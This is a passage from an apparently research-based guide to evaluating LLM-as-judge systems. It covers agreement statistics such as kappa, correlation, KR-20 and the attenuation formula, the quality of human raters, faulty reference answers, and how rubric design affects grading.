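*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some judges that do well on correlation do poorly on kappa. In the study, 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three trained people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. Its average kappa with the individual humans then had to be no more than one standard deviation below the humans' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 of the 36 passed this second test. GPT-4o was one of the nine that failed, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

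Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. The worked example supports that in principle, as do Sunkavalli's essay judges, which had similar correlations but average scores more than 200 points apart. But the *Judge's Verdict* results are weaker evidence than they look. All 27 successful judges had correlations of 0.826 or more, and none of the nine that failed exceeded 0.823, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same judges. Correlation and kappa diverge more clearly among weak judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B both had correlations of 0.67, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62.

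Four of the successful judges agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed with one another, by over one standard deviation. These judges may be more accurate than a single person, or they may miss subtleties over which people reasonably differ. The data aren't enough to tell which, and the standard deviation is based on only three pairs of humans.

### Criteria that are met or not met

Many rubrics ask only whether a response meets each criterion, and in that case several of these measures give the same value. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on model judges and worked out which statistics add information. With two possible verdicts, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are always equal, because ranking two values only relabels them in the same order, which doesn't change Pearson's correlation. Two other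 popular statistics, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, also have this value, so reporting all five gives no more evidence than reporting one.

Let TP and TN be the numbers of verdicts where judge and human agree on "met" and "not met". Let FP count the cases where only the judge marks the criterion as met, and FN those where only the human does. Then

φ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

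Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when judge and human mark the same share of criteria as met (or when both are zero). Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat the gap between them as a sign that the judge is too strict or too lenient. But the gap is a weak sign, and it is easier to compare the two percentages directly. In one of their examples, the human marks 50% of criteria as met and the judge marks 60%, yet kappa is 0.40 and phi is 0.41.

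None of these coefficients shows the direction of the errors either. Swapping FP and FN turns a lenient judge into a strict one but leaves every coefficient the same. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to publish all four counts.

Kappa can also be far below percent agreement when few responses meet a criterion. Suppose people mark a criterion as met in 10 of 100 responses, and a judge finds five of those and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.64. A judge that always answered "not met" would agree 90% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Some researchers consider this gap a defect of kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because most items in its validation sets have the same expected label, and reports Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) instead. With two labels,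 PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, so the judge that always answers "not met" would get a high score of 0.80.

Raw agreement can exceed kappa for reasons other than chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of responses. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Ties probably explain much of the rest of the gap, because raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where one response in each pair is always better, the same judge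 had 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.87, which is about what correcting for chance would give.

How "cannot assess" verdicts are treated affects agreement as well as the score. Rao and Callison-Burch give a table of 100 verdicts in which the judge and the human each abstain 20 times. Kappa is 0.42 if every case with an abstention is left out, 0.39 if abstentions count as "not met", and 0.37 if they count as a third verdict. The 0.42 describes only the 70 cases where neither abstained, so a judge could raise it by abstaining on hard cases.

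Pooling verdicts across criteria matters more. In another of their examples, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy, common criterion and 0.2 on a hard, rare one. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven-point checklist begins with the kind of score the judge gives, since that determines which statistics make sense. For met-or-not verdicts, they ask researchers to report raw agreement, kappa, at most one of the five equivalent coefficients, and the four counts. They also ask how researchers handled abstentions and ties, how often these occurred, and how researchers combined criteria. If every verdict on a criterion is the same, the correlations are undefined, and researchers should report them as undefined instead of dropping the criterion. For graded scores, Rao and Callison-Burch prefer weighted kappa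 or another measure that accounts for the distance between scores. For a panel of judges, Fleiss' kappa (a version for several raters) and Krippendorff's alpha are nearly identical on met-or-not verdicts, so one of them is enough.

### When the responses are alike

Judge B now scores six new responses that differ less in quality. The humans score them 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, and B makes the same two mistakes as before, giving 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4. Its mean absolute error is still 0.33, but Pearson's correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.50, kappa from 0.57 to 0.33, weighted kappa from 0.90 to 0.50, and ICC(2,1) from 0.92 to 0.55.

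Statisticians call this range restriction. The coefficients measure a rater's errors relative to the differences between responses, so they fall when those differences shrink, even though the rater is no worse. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* makes the same point about doctors, who look less reliable when their patients are all similar. Likewise, a judge will look less reliable when tested only on answers from one strong model than when tested on a mixture of good and bad answers.

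A low correlation may therefore mean little. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compares GPT-4o's marks with human marks for several models' answers to questions from Japan's national school assessment. Across models, the correlation was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. But the Japanese test had only four open questions, and most models got about 25% right by the human marking, so the judge had almost no difference between models to detect.

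Researchers can also raise a coefficient by choosing varied responses. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 samples of model behaviour drawn from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. The paper warns that this sampling widened the range of scores and that its agreement figures apply only to those samples. The simplest safeguard is to report any coefficient with the standard deviation of the human scores and the mean absolute error, which doesn't depend on that standard deviation.

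### Reliability without ground truth

Human scores are expensive, so it is tempting to use a statistic that needs only the judge's own verdicts. Educational testing has several. The best known is the Kuder–Richardson formula 20, or KR-20, which dates from 1937 and measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. For a rubric with *K* met-or-not criteria,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

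where pⱼ is the share of responses that meet criterion *j*, and s² is now the variance of the total scores. If responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 describes the judge. He constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions and decided in advance which of ten facts each answer would contain, so he knew the correct verdicts. He often replaced a missing fact with a similar-looking sentence on a related point. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free verdicts. A perfect grader would therefore get almost the same value, so 0.52 does not measure the judge's reliability.

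The formula contains no term for the judge, because one judge with one prompt gives no variation between raters to measure. The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. Its errors instead tended to cluster in the same responses and questions, which kept KR-20 higher.

Zhu then simulated sets of responses with different amounts of variation in quality. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, the average KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for responses of equal underlying quality to 0.68 for the most varied set. This difference is again due to range restriction. KR-20 was even slightly higher for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set (0.457) than for a judge with a 10% error rate on a less varied one (0.451).

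Two other borrowed statistics failed in a different way, because neither measures how often the judge's decisions are correct. With a pass mark of five of the ten facts, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, which comes from generalizability theory, was 0.600, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812. On the error-free verdicts, both were even lower, at 0.543 and 0.781. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten facts as a sample from a wider subject and estimates whether a response would still deserve its pass or fail on that subject.

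Zhu recommends error rates measured against ground truth instead. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the facts they lacked (false accepts) and missed 0.1% of the facts they contained (false rejects). In one false accept, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. These rates show that the judge is lenient, and breaking them down by criterion shows where. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so those are the ones to rewrite.

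Zhu recommends that teams that still want to report a reliability coefficient also report the spread of the responses and the value the coefficient would have if the verdicts contained no errors, at least on a labelled subset. A team with no ground truth can reword the judge's instructions several times and measure how much the scores change. Three wordings were too few for a precise estimate in Zhu's simulations, and repeating the same prompt measures only the randomness of the model's output.

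The experiment used only one judge, and the task was artificially easy because the facts appeared word for word in the answers. The judge also returned no usable verdict for 30 answers. Counting those as errors lowers the accuracy of its pass-or-fail decisions from 92.8% to 79.5%, a larger drop than its wrong verdicts caused.

How well a judge agrees with people depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts' ratings and 0.04 with five crowdworkers' ratings. Both panels were internally consistent, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the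 crowdworkers' ratings depended mostly on the news article. An agreement coefficient can't show which panel was right, so a report should always say whose scores it used.

The table below matches common questions to the statistics that answer them.

| Question | Statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many points off is a typical score? | Mean absolute error | Length of the scale |
| Is the judge too severe or too lenient? | Average signed error | Standard deviation of the human scores |
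| Does it put responses in the right order? | Spearman or Kendall's τ_b | Number of ties |
| Do its scores rise in step with human scores? | Pearson | Average signed error |
| Does it give the same graded score as people? | Weighted kappa or ICC(2,1) | Standard deviation of the human scores |
| Do several raters agree when some scores are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha | The distance used |
| Does it apply a met-or-not criterion correctly? | False-accept and false-reject rates, with kappa | The four counts and the abstentions |
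| Are its pass-or-fail decisions right? | Accuracy against ground truth | The pass mark and any unusable outputs |
| Does the wording of the prompt change its scores? | Variance across reworded prompts | Number of wordings |
| Do the criteria rank responses consistently? | KR-20 | Its value on error-free verdicts |

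## Collecting human scores and knowing their limits

Mistakes in human scores count against any judge tested on them. Having more people score each response reduces some of these mistakes but not others.

### Choosing raters and combining their scores

The organiser of a scoring project first decides whose judgment the scores should represent. Physicians are suited to scoring drug doses, while ordinary users may be better judges of whether an explanation is easy to follow. A pilot can show whether the chosen raters notice the differences that matter. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, differences between the systems that wrote them accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings. For crowdworkers, the figure was about 1%, no more than chance would produce, so their ratings would have been useless for ranking the systems.

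Next, the raters practise by scoring the same set of responses with the rubric, comparing their scores with ones that experienced raters have agreed on, and discussing the differences. Practice often exposes gaps in the rubric, which the organiser should fix before the real scoring begins.

At least two raters then score each response independently, since one score per response gives no way to estimate error. They shouldn't know which model wrote the response or what score anyone else gave it. Drawing raters at random from a pool keeps one severe person from scoring all of one model's responses. The makers of ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, drew two raters for each essay from a pool of 26, as Uto (2026) reports in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*

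The organiser should measure agreement before the raters see each other's scores. Narayanan's experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see their colleagues' first scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some experts may have corrected real mistakes, and others may have deferred to their colleagues, but we can't tell from the higher alpha how much each contributed.

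Finally, the organiser combines the scores. Suppose three raters give a response 5, 5 and 2. The mean is 4 and a majority vote gives 5. An adjudicator, usually a more experienced rater who settles disagreements, might choose 2 after noticing an error that the raters who gave 5 missed.

Averaging assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale and that raters' errors tend to cancel out. Voting assumes that there is one right verdict and that most raters find it. If three raters each have an 80% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. If a subtle criterion cuts each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than using a single rater. Adjudication assumes that the adjudicator is more accurate than the raters. Adjudicators usually see only disputed responses, so they miss mistakes that both raters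 made.

Some organisers take the higher of two scores, as in several of the ASAP essay sets. This turns random error into an upward bias. If the two raters' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation, the higher score is too high by 0.56 of that standard deviation on average.

Organisers can also give better raters more weight. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. The model assumes each item has a single true label, and it can underrate an expert who often disagrees with a less careful majority.

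### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas studied how much physicians' verdicts on HealthBench depend on the physician and how much on the criterion. In their data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judged whether a response met a specific criterion from the 34 consensus criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The analysis treats each verdict, coded 1 or 0, as the sum of an overall mean, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a remainder.

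| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share reflects the fact that some physicians consistently grade more harshly than others. The criterion share reflects the fact that responses meet some criteria more often than others. This isn't disagreement, since two physicians can agree that a response fails a demanding criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the statistical model.

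Because the model has no term for the response, the remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and cases where they agreed that one response met a criterion and another didn't. A rough calculation separates the two. For met-or-not verdicts, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree, or about 0.11. Subtracting the physician share leaves about 0.106, so roughly 0.04 of the 0.148 remainder is differences between responses that physicians agreed on.

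Most attempts to explain the remainder failed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their rate of disagreement. Adding HealthBench's themes and categories to the model barely changed the remainder. Response length and criterion wording predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

Missing information did affect disagreement. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled what was uncertain about the conversation. The table compares the odds of disagreement (the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without) with the odds when nothing was uncertain.

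| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Replacing physicians who score harshly would achieve little in a similar project. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting criteria also looks unpromising, but the study covered only the 34 shared criteria. The thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations may be less clear.

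Adding the missing details to the conversations is more promising. If cases with missing information had the same disagreement rate as those with no uncertainty, disagreement in this subset would fall by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%, even though the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. This estimate assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, and the study didn't test this by having physicians regrade the conversations with the details added. Some conversations also test whether a model asks for missing details, and adding them would remove the test.

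Borgohain and Mariathas point out further limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements had no majority. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, which makes it hard to tell whether specialists agree more within their own field. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show whether a physician would give the same verdict on another day. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

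### How human error limits a judge's measured agreement

Even a perfect judge will disagree with imperfect human scores. To see by how much, write one rater's score as

x = t + e,

where *t* is the average score that a very large pool of similar raters would give the response, and *e* is this rater's error, which is unrelated to *t*. The reliability of a single score is the share of its variance that comes from *t*:

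ρ = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e)).

If two raters make independent errors of the same typical size, ρ is also the correlation between their scores. Now suppose that a judge gives scores ŷ, and that its errors are unrelated to the rater's. Then Cov(ŷ, x) = Cov(ŷ, t), and so

Corr(ŷ, x) = Corr(ŷ, t) × SD(t)/SD(x) = Corr(ŷ, t) × √ρ.

This is a version of the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. The judge's correlation with *t* can't exceed 1, so its expected correlation with the rater can't exceed √ρ. With a reliability of 0.70, the cap is √0.70, or about 0.84.

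Averaging several raters raises the cap. The mean of *k* raters still contains *t*, but independent errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to Var(e)/k. If we set the total variance of one rater's score to 1, then Var(t) = ρ and Var(e) = 1 − ρ. The reliability of the mean is therefore

ρₖ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For three raters it gives 2.1/2.4, or 0.875, and the cap rises to √0.875, or 0.94.

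| Raters | Reliability of the mean | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Real raters are often less reliable than this. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated models' interpretations of what others had said, and the reliability of a single rating was between 0.49 and 0.55. If one rating has a reliability of 0.50, it takes nine raters to reach 0.90. For HealthBench, the variance figures above imply a reliability of about 0.39 for one physician's verdict, which gives a cap of about 0.63.

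A new human rater would fall below this cap. The rater's correlation with *t* is √ρ, so the formula gives √ρ × √ρₖ for their correlation with the panel's mean. With a reliability of 0.70 and a panel of three, this is 0.78. A judge that correlates 0.75 with the panel is therefore worse than one more rater, even though 0.75 is higher than the 0.70 correlation between any two raters. The judge looks better than it is because it is compared with an average, which contains less error than a single score.

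Uto found this pattern in the ELLIPSE essays. Averaged over six traits such as grammar and vocabulary, the weighted kappa between two human raters was 0.50. A scoring model built on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.54 against the mean of the two raters. Uto estimates that a single human would reach 0.58 against that mean, so the model was below human level even though its score was higher than the kappa between the raters. The cap, which is the estimated score of a perfect model, was 0.82. With a large panel, the human level and the cap are further apart. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners. The cap was 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with the panel was only about 0.6.

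For squared error, human noise sets a floor. Under the same assumptions,

E((ŷ − x̄)²) = E((ŷ − t)²) + Var(e)/k,

where x̄ is the panel's mean, so a perfect judge would still have an error of Var(e)/k. The mean squared difference between two raters is about twice Var(e), which makes the floor easy to estimate. For Mao and colleagues' mathematics answers, one evaluator's noise contributes only about 0.09, which explains almost none of the best judge's error.

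Some researchers divide a judge's correlation by √ρ to estimate what it would be with error-free human scores. The result can exceed 1, as Moss (2019) shows in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*. For example, an observed correlation of 0.90 and a human reliability of 0.70 give 1.08. Chance variation in a small sample or a reliability estimate that is too low can cause this. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) averages workers' ratings by occupation and estimates a reliability of only 0.093, which would cap the correlation at about 0.30. But different workers had rated different tasks within an occupation, so differences between tasks and between people both lowered the estimate. The paper warns against treating 0.30 as a universal ceiling.

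### Errors that more raters don't fix

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they share a preference for long responses, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and their agreement makes the scores look more reliable than they are. A judge with the same preference can then reach the cap, while a judge that ignores length falls short of it.

A wrong reference answer causes the same problem, because everyone who uses it marks the same correct responses as wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions, and the answers were hard-to-guess numbers. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each time the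 model's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Each faulty solution, if left uncorrected, would have lowered the model's score by two percentage points.

Faulty references lower the scores of strong models by the most points. If a share *w* of the references is wrong and correct answers never match them, a model with true accuracy *a* scores a(1 − w). With 10% of references wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 98% scores about 88%, and one with a true accuracy of 50% scores 45%.

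Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for such faults on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 250 questions from four physics benchmarks. The original graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at these questions, but the model was actually wrong on 12 of them. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader rejected P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

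Reviewing only rejected answers can raise a model's score but not lower it. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after reviewers dropped 86 of the 202 questions. They had picked those 86 for review because the model failed them, so dropping them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. Faulty questions stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the reference. Such matches are unlikely when answers are hard to guess, as in *TheoPhysEval*, but they are common enough with short or multiple-choice answers that reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted responses.

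Raters can also share an expectation about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models on three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. A web page described the model either accurately or as if it were a stronger or weaker one. Before using it, people who had seen the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores depended on which model people had actually used. The description had no effect on them.

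People in this study rated a whole model after a long session, so the results don't show how much a model's name would change the score of a single response under a detailed rubric. But hiding the name takes almost no effort, and adding raters who have all read the same description would not remove the bias.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Averaging makes most sense if each response deserves one score and raters miss it at random. Many researchers now reject that assumption for at least some tasks. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as misreading the instructions, from legitimate differences in what people value. They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between responses, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. They argue that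 datasets should preserve legitimate differences as a goal in itself, because a single label erases minority views.

Disagreement also persists as more people give ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence of this from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But a lasting split doesn't prove that both views are legitimate. If a confusing response leads each rater to the wrong verdict 40% of the time, a thousand raters will still split about 60 to 40. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out whether the split reflects stable views.

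Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their answers. Two months later, each of them judged whether the explained answers, including their own, were valid. These verdicts should depend mainly on the sentence pair if the disagreement came from difficult sentences, but on who was judging and whose answer it was if people had stable views of their own. The variance associated with the sentence pair was 0.94, compared with 1.16 for the person judging and 0.23 for particular combinations of judge and answerer.

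Chew and colleagues conclude that individual views describe the data better than a single truth, but the evidence for this is thin. The study had only four raters, and the largest component measures how strict each one was, which many rating studies would treat as rater severity and correct for. Only the 0.23 reflects who tends to agree with whom. They acknowledge that even this could come from a shared shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

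Disagreement among annotators may still be useful for training. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compares two models trained to find enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The model trained on the distribution of annotators' votes found 70.6% of them, while the model trained on the majority label found 60.8%. The training objective also differed, so the vote distributions may not account for the whole gain. *ORCA* (2025) applies the idea to grading by modeling the spread of human verdicts on whether an answer to a question about an audio clip is correct.

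For rubric scores, how to handle disagreement between raters should depend on the criterion. If raters disagree about whether a response states a drug's maximum dose, they should reread it, because that question has one right answer. There may be no single right answer about whether the tone is reassuring. HealthBench is a less clear case, because physicians disagreed more when information was missing, perhaps because they filled the gaps with different assumptions. If so, the organiser should state the assumption before collecting more scores.

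Publishing every rater's score lets other researchers make this choice themselves. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 1, 5 and 5, but the raters disagreed only in the second case. HelpSteer2, one of the two preference datasets, originally included only average scores, and its makers later released the individual ones. When a decision requires a single result, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

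## How rubric design changes agreement

Researchers test rubric design by changing the rubric and having judges grade the same responses again. Some then measure whether judges agree with one another, and others measure whether judges agree with people. A change can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

### Reference answers and criteria

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested which parts of a rubric a judge needs, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in subjects from physics to Chinese composition. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, extracted each question's rubric from the published exam files. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Each of these six versions answered the questions and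 graded every version's answers three times.

Without human graders, Lin checked the judges with two extra answer sheets. One was empty and should have earned nothing, and the other held the official answers and should have earned nearly full marks. In the main study's 3,456 verdicts, the empty sheet always got zero and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The judges therefore scored both extremes correctly, but this doesn't show that they scored partly correct answers accurately.

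The judges then graded 12 of the questions again with parts of the rubric missing. The table shows the results. The last column gives the spread between the six writers' scores as a share of the spread under the full rubric. Each figure is the median for the five questions on which the writers clearly differed.

| What the judges saw besides the question | ICC(2,1) among judges | Change in average score | Spread between writers |
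|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6% of full marks | 114% |
| Nothing | 0.628 | +7.4% of full marks | 68% |

Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent, mainly on questions they couldn't solve themselves. They still distinguished between the writers on a mathematics question and a civics question, but on two of the other three questions, the spread in the writers' scores fell to about a third of its earlier size.

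The evidence against criteria is weaker than the table suggests. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so the second and third conditions were the same for them. An official exam answer may also show which steps earn marks, and so already include much of what the criteria would add.

With the full rubric, raising a judge's reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.6% of full marks. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as the cheap judges. At high effort, these two had an ICC of 0.813 with each other, compared with 0.913 for the two cheapest judges. Lin concludes that grading with a rubric needs little intelligence. But the experiment had no human scores, so it shows only that cheap and expensive judges agree. Mao and colleagues' judges also had a reference solution with points for each step, and even the best of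 them usually did not match the expert's score.

Lin's judges gave the six writers' essays scores that differed by at most 4% of full marks, even with a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from better prose, and only human graders could settle which.

Other studies also find that references help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open models chose the better of two responses. With a reference, the average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Average accuracy rose only slightly with more references, from 81.4% with one to 82.3% with five. Extra references helped more in *MORQA* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, where using more than one expert reference generally raised judges' correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points. The exception was a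 set of dermatology questions, possibly because the experts' answers varied widely.

References can make judges less accurate when many different responses are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. A judge that saw only the summary scored 0.565, and one that also saw a correct reference summary scored 0.552. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints much more precise, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. References helped on questions with a single answer.

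Kumar and colleagues also found evidence for using criteria. When they varied four kinds of input separately, stating what the response had to do reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input did. All of the improvement in finding real errors came from the source material. Criteria may therefore prevent unjustified complaints even where they don't help a judge find mistakes.

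### One overall score or several

Splitting quality into criteria should make grading easier because the judge considers one thing at a time. Huynh and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, using essays from three ASAP prompts and 250 model responses to written instructions. People had scored the essays overall and on traits such as organization. Experts had scored the responses overall and answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement.

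The table shows Kendall's τ_b between judge and human scores. For essays, the last three columns are averages over four or five traits.

| Task | Judge | One overall score | Criteria in one call | Criteria in separate calls | Separate calls, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| First essay about a text | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
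| | Llama | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Second essay about a text | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Llama | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Llama | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Scoring criteria separately didn't consistently improve the judges' agreement with people. It helped GPT-4o on the argumentative essay, whose overall rubric requires the rater to weigh many things at once, but not on the two essays with simpler rubrics. These comparisons are rough because the essays' overall scores and trait scores come from different datasets with different raters. For instructions, the same experts gave both kinds of score, so the comparison is cleaner, and the overall score did better. One possible reason is that the criteria were combined as the share of "yes" answers, which weighted every criterion equally, while the experts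 probably cared about some requirements more than others.

Asking about several criteria in one call often lowers agreement with people. On the instruction task, it cut τ_b from about 0.46 to 0.17, because both judges answered "yes" far too often. Agreement also fell on most of the essay traits, though by less, perhaps because the judge's first impression carried over to later criteria. GPT-4o was an exception on essay content, where using one call matched people's scores better on both essays about a text.

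Two other studies support scoring each criterion in a separate call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that putting several criteria in one call lowered judges' accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient at every position in the rubric, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the effect of grading several criteria in one call depended on what was being graded. For research reports, putting two to four criteria in a call lowered a judge's overall result by at most 6.5 points and sometimes raised it. For coding agents' work, putting five criteria in a call lowered Kimi K2.6's result by 19.7 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.4 points.

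Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more, because a rubric with 12 criteria requires sending the response to the judge 12 times. For short or simple responses, it is worth testing whether the extra calls change the scores.

### Examples and longer explanations

The last column of the table above shows agreement when the separate calls also include three scored examples and some background. These additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay trait, but lowered Llama's on four of the five traits of the argumentative essay. Llama's largest drop was on word choice, from 0.547 to 0.507. GPT-4o had started well behind Llama on that essay, and the examples only brought it level, so they may help most when a judge would otherwise misread the scale.

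Examples also need to match the item being graded. In the essay tests, each example answered the same prompt as the essay and used the same rubric. In the instruction tests, the examples came with different yes-or-no questions and made little difference to the separate verdicts.

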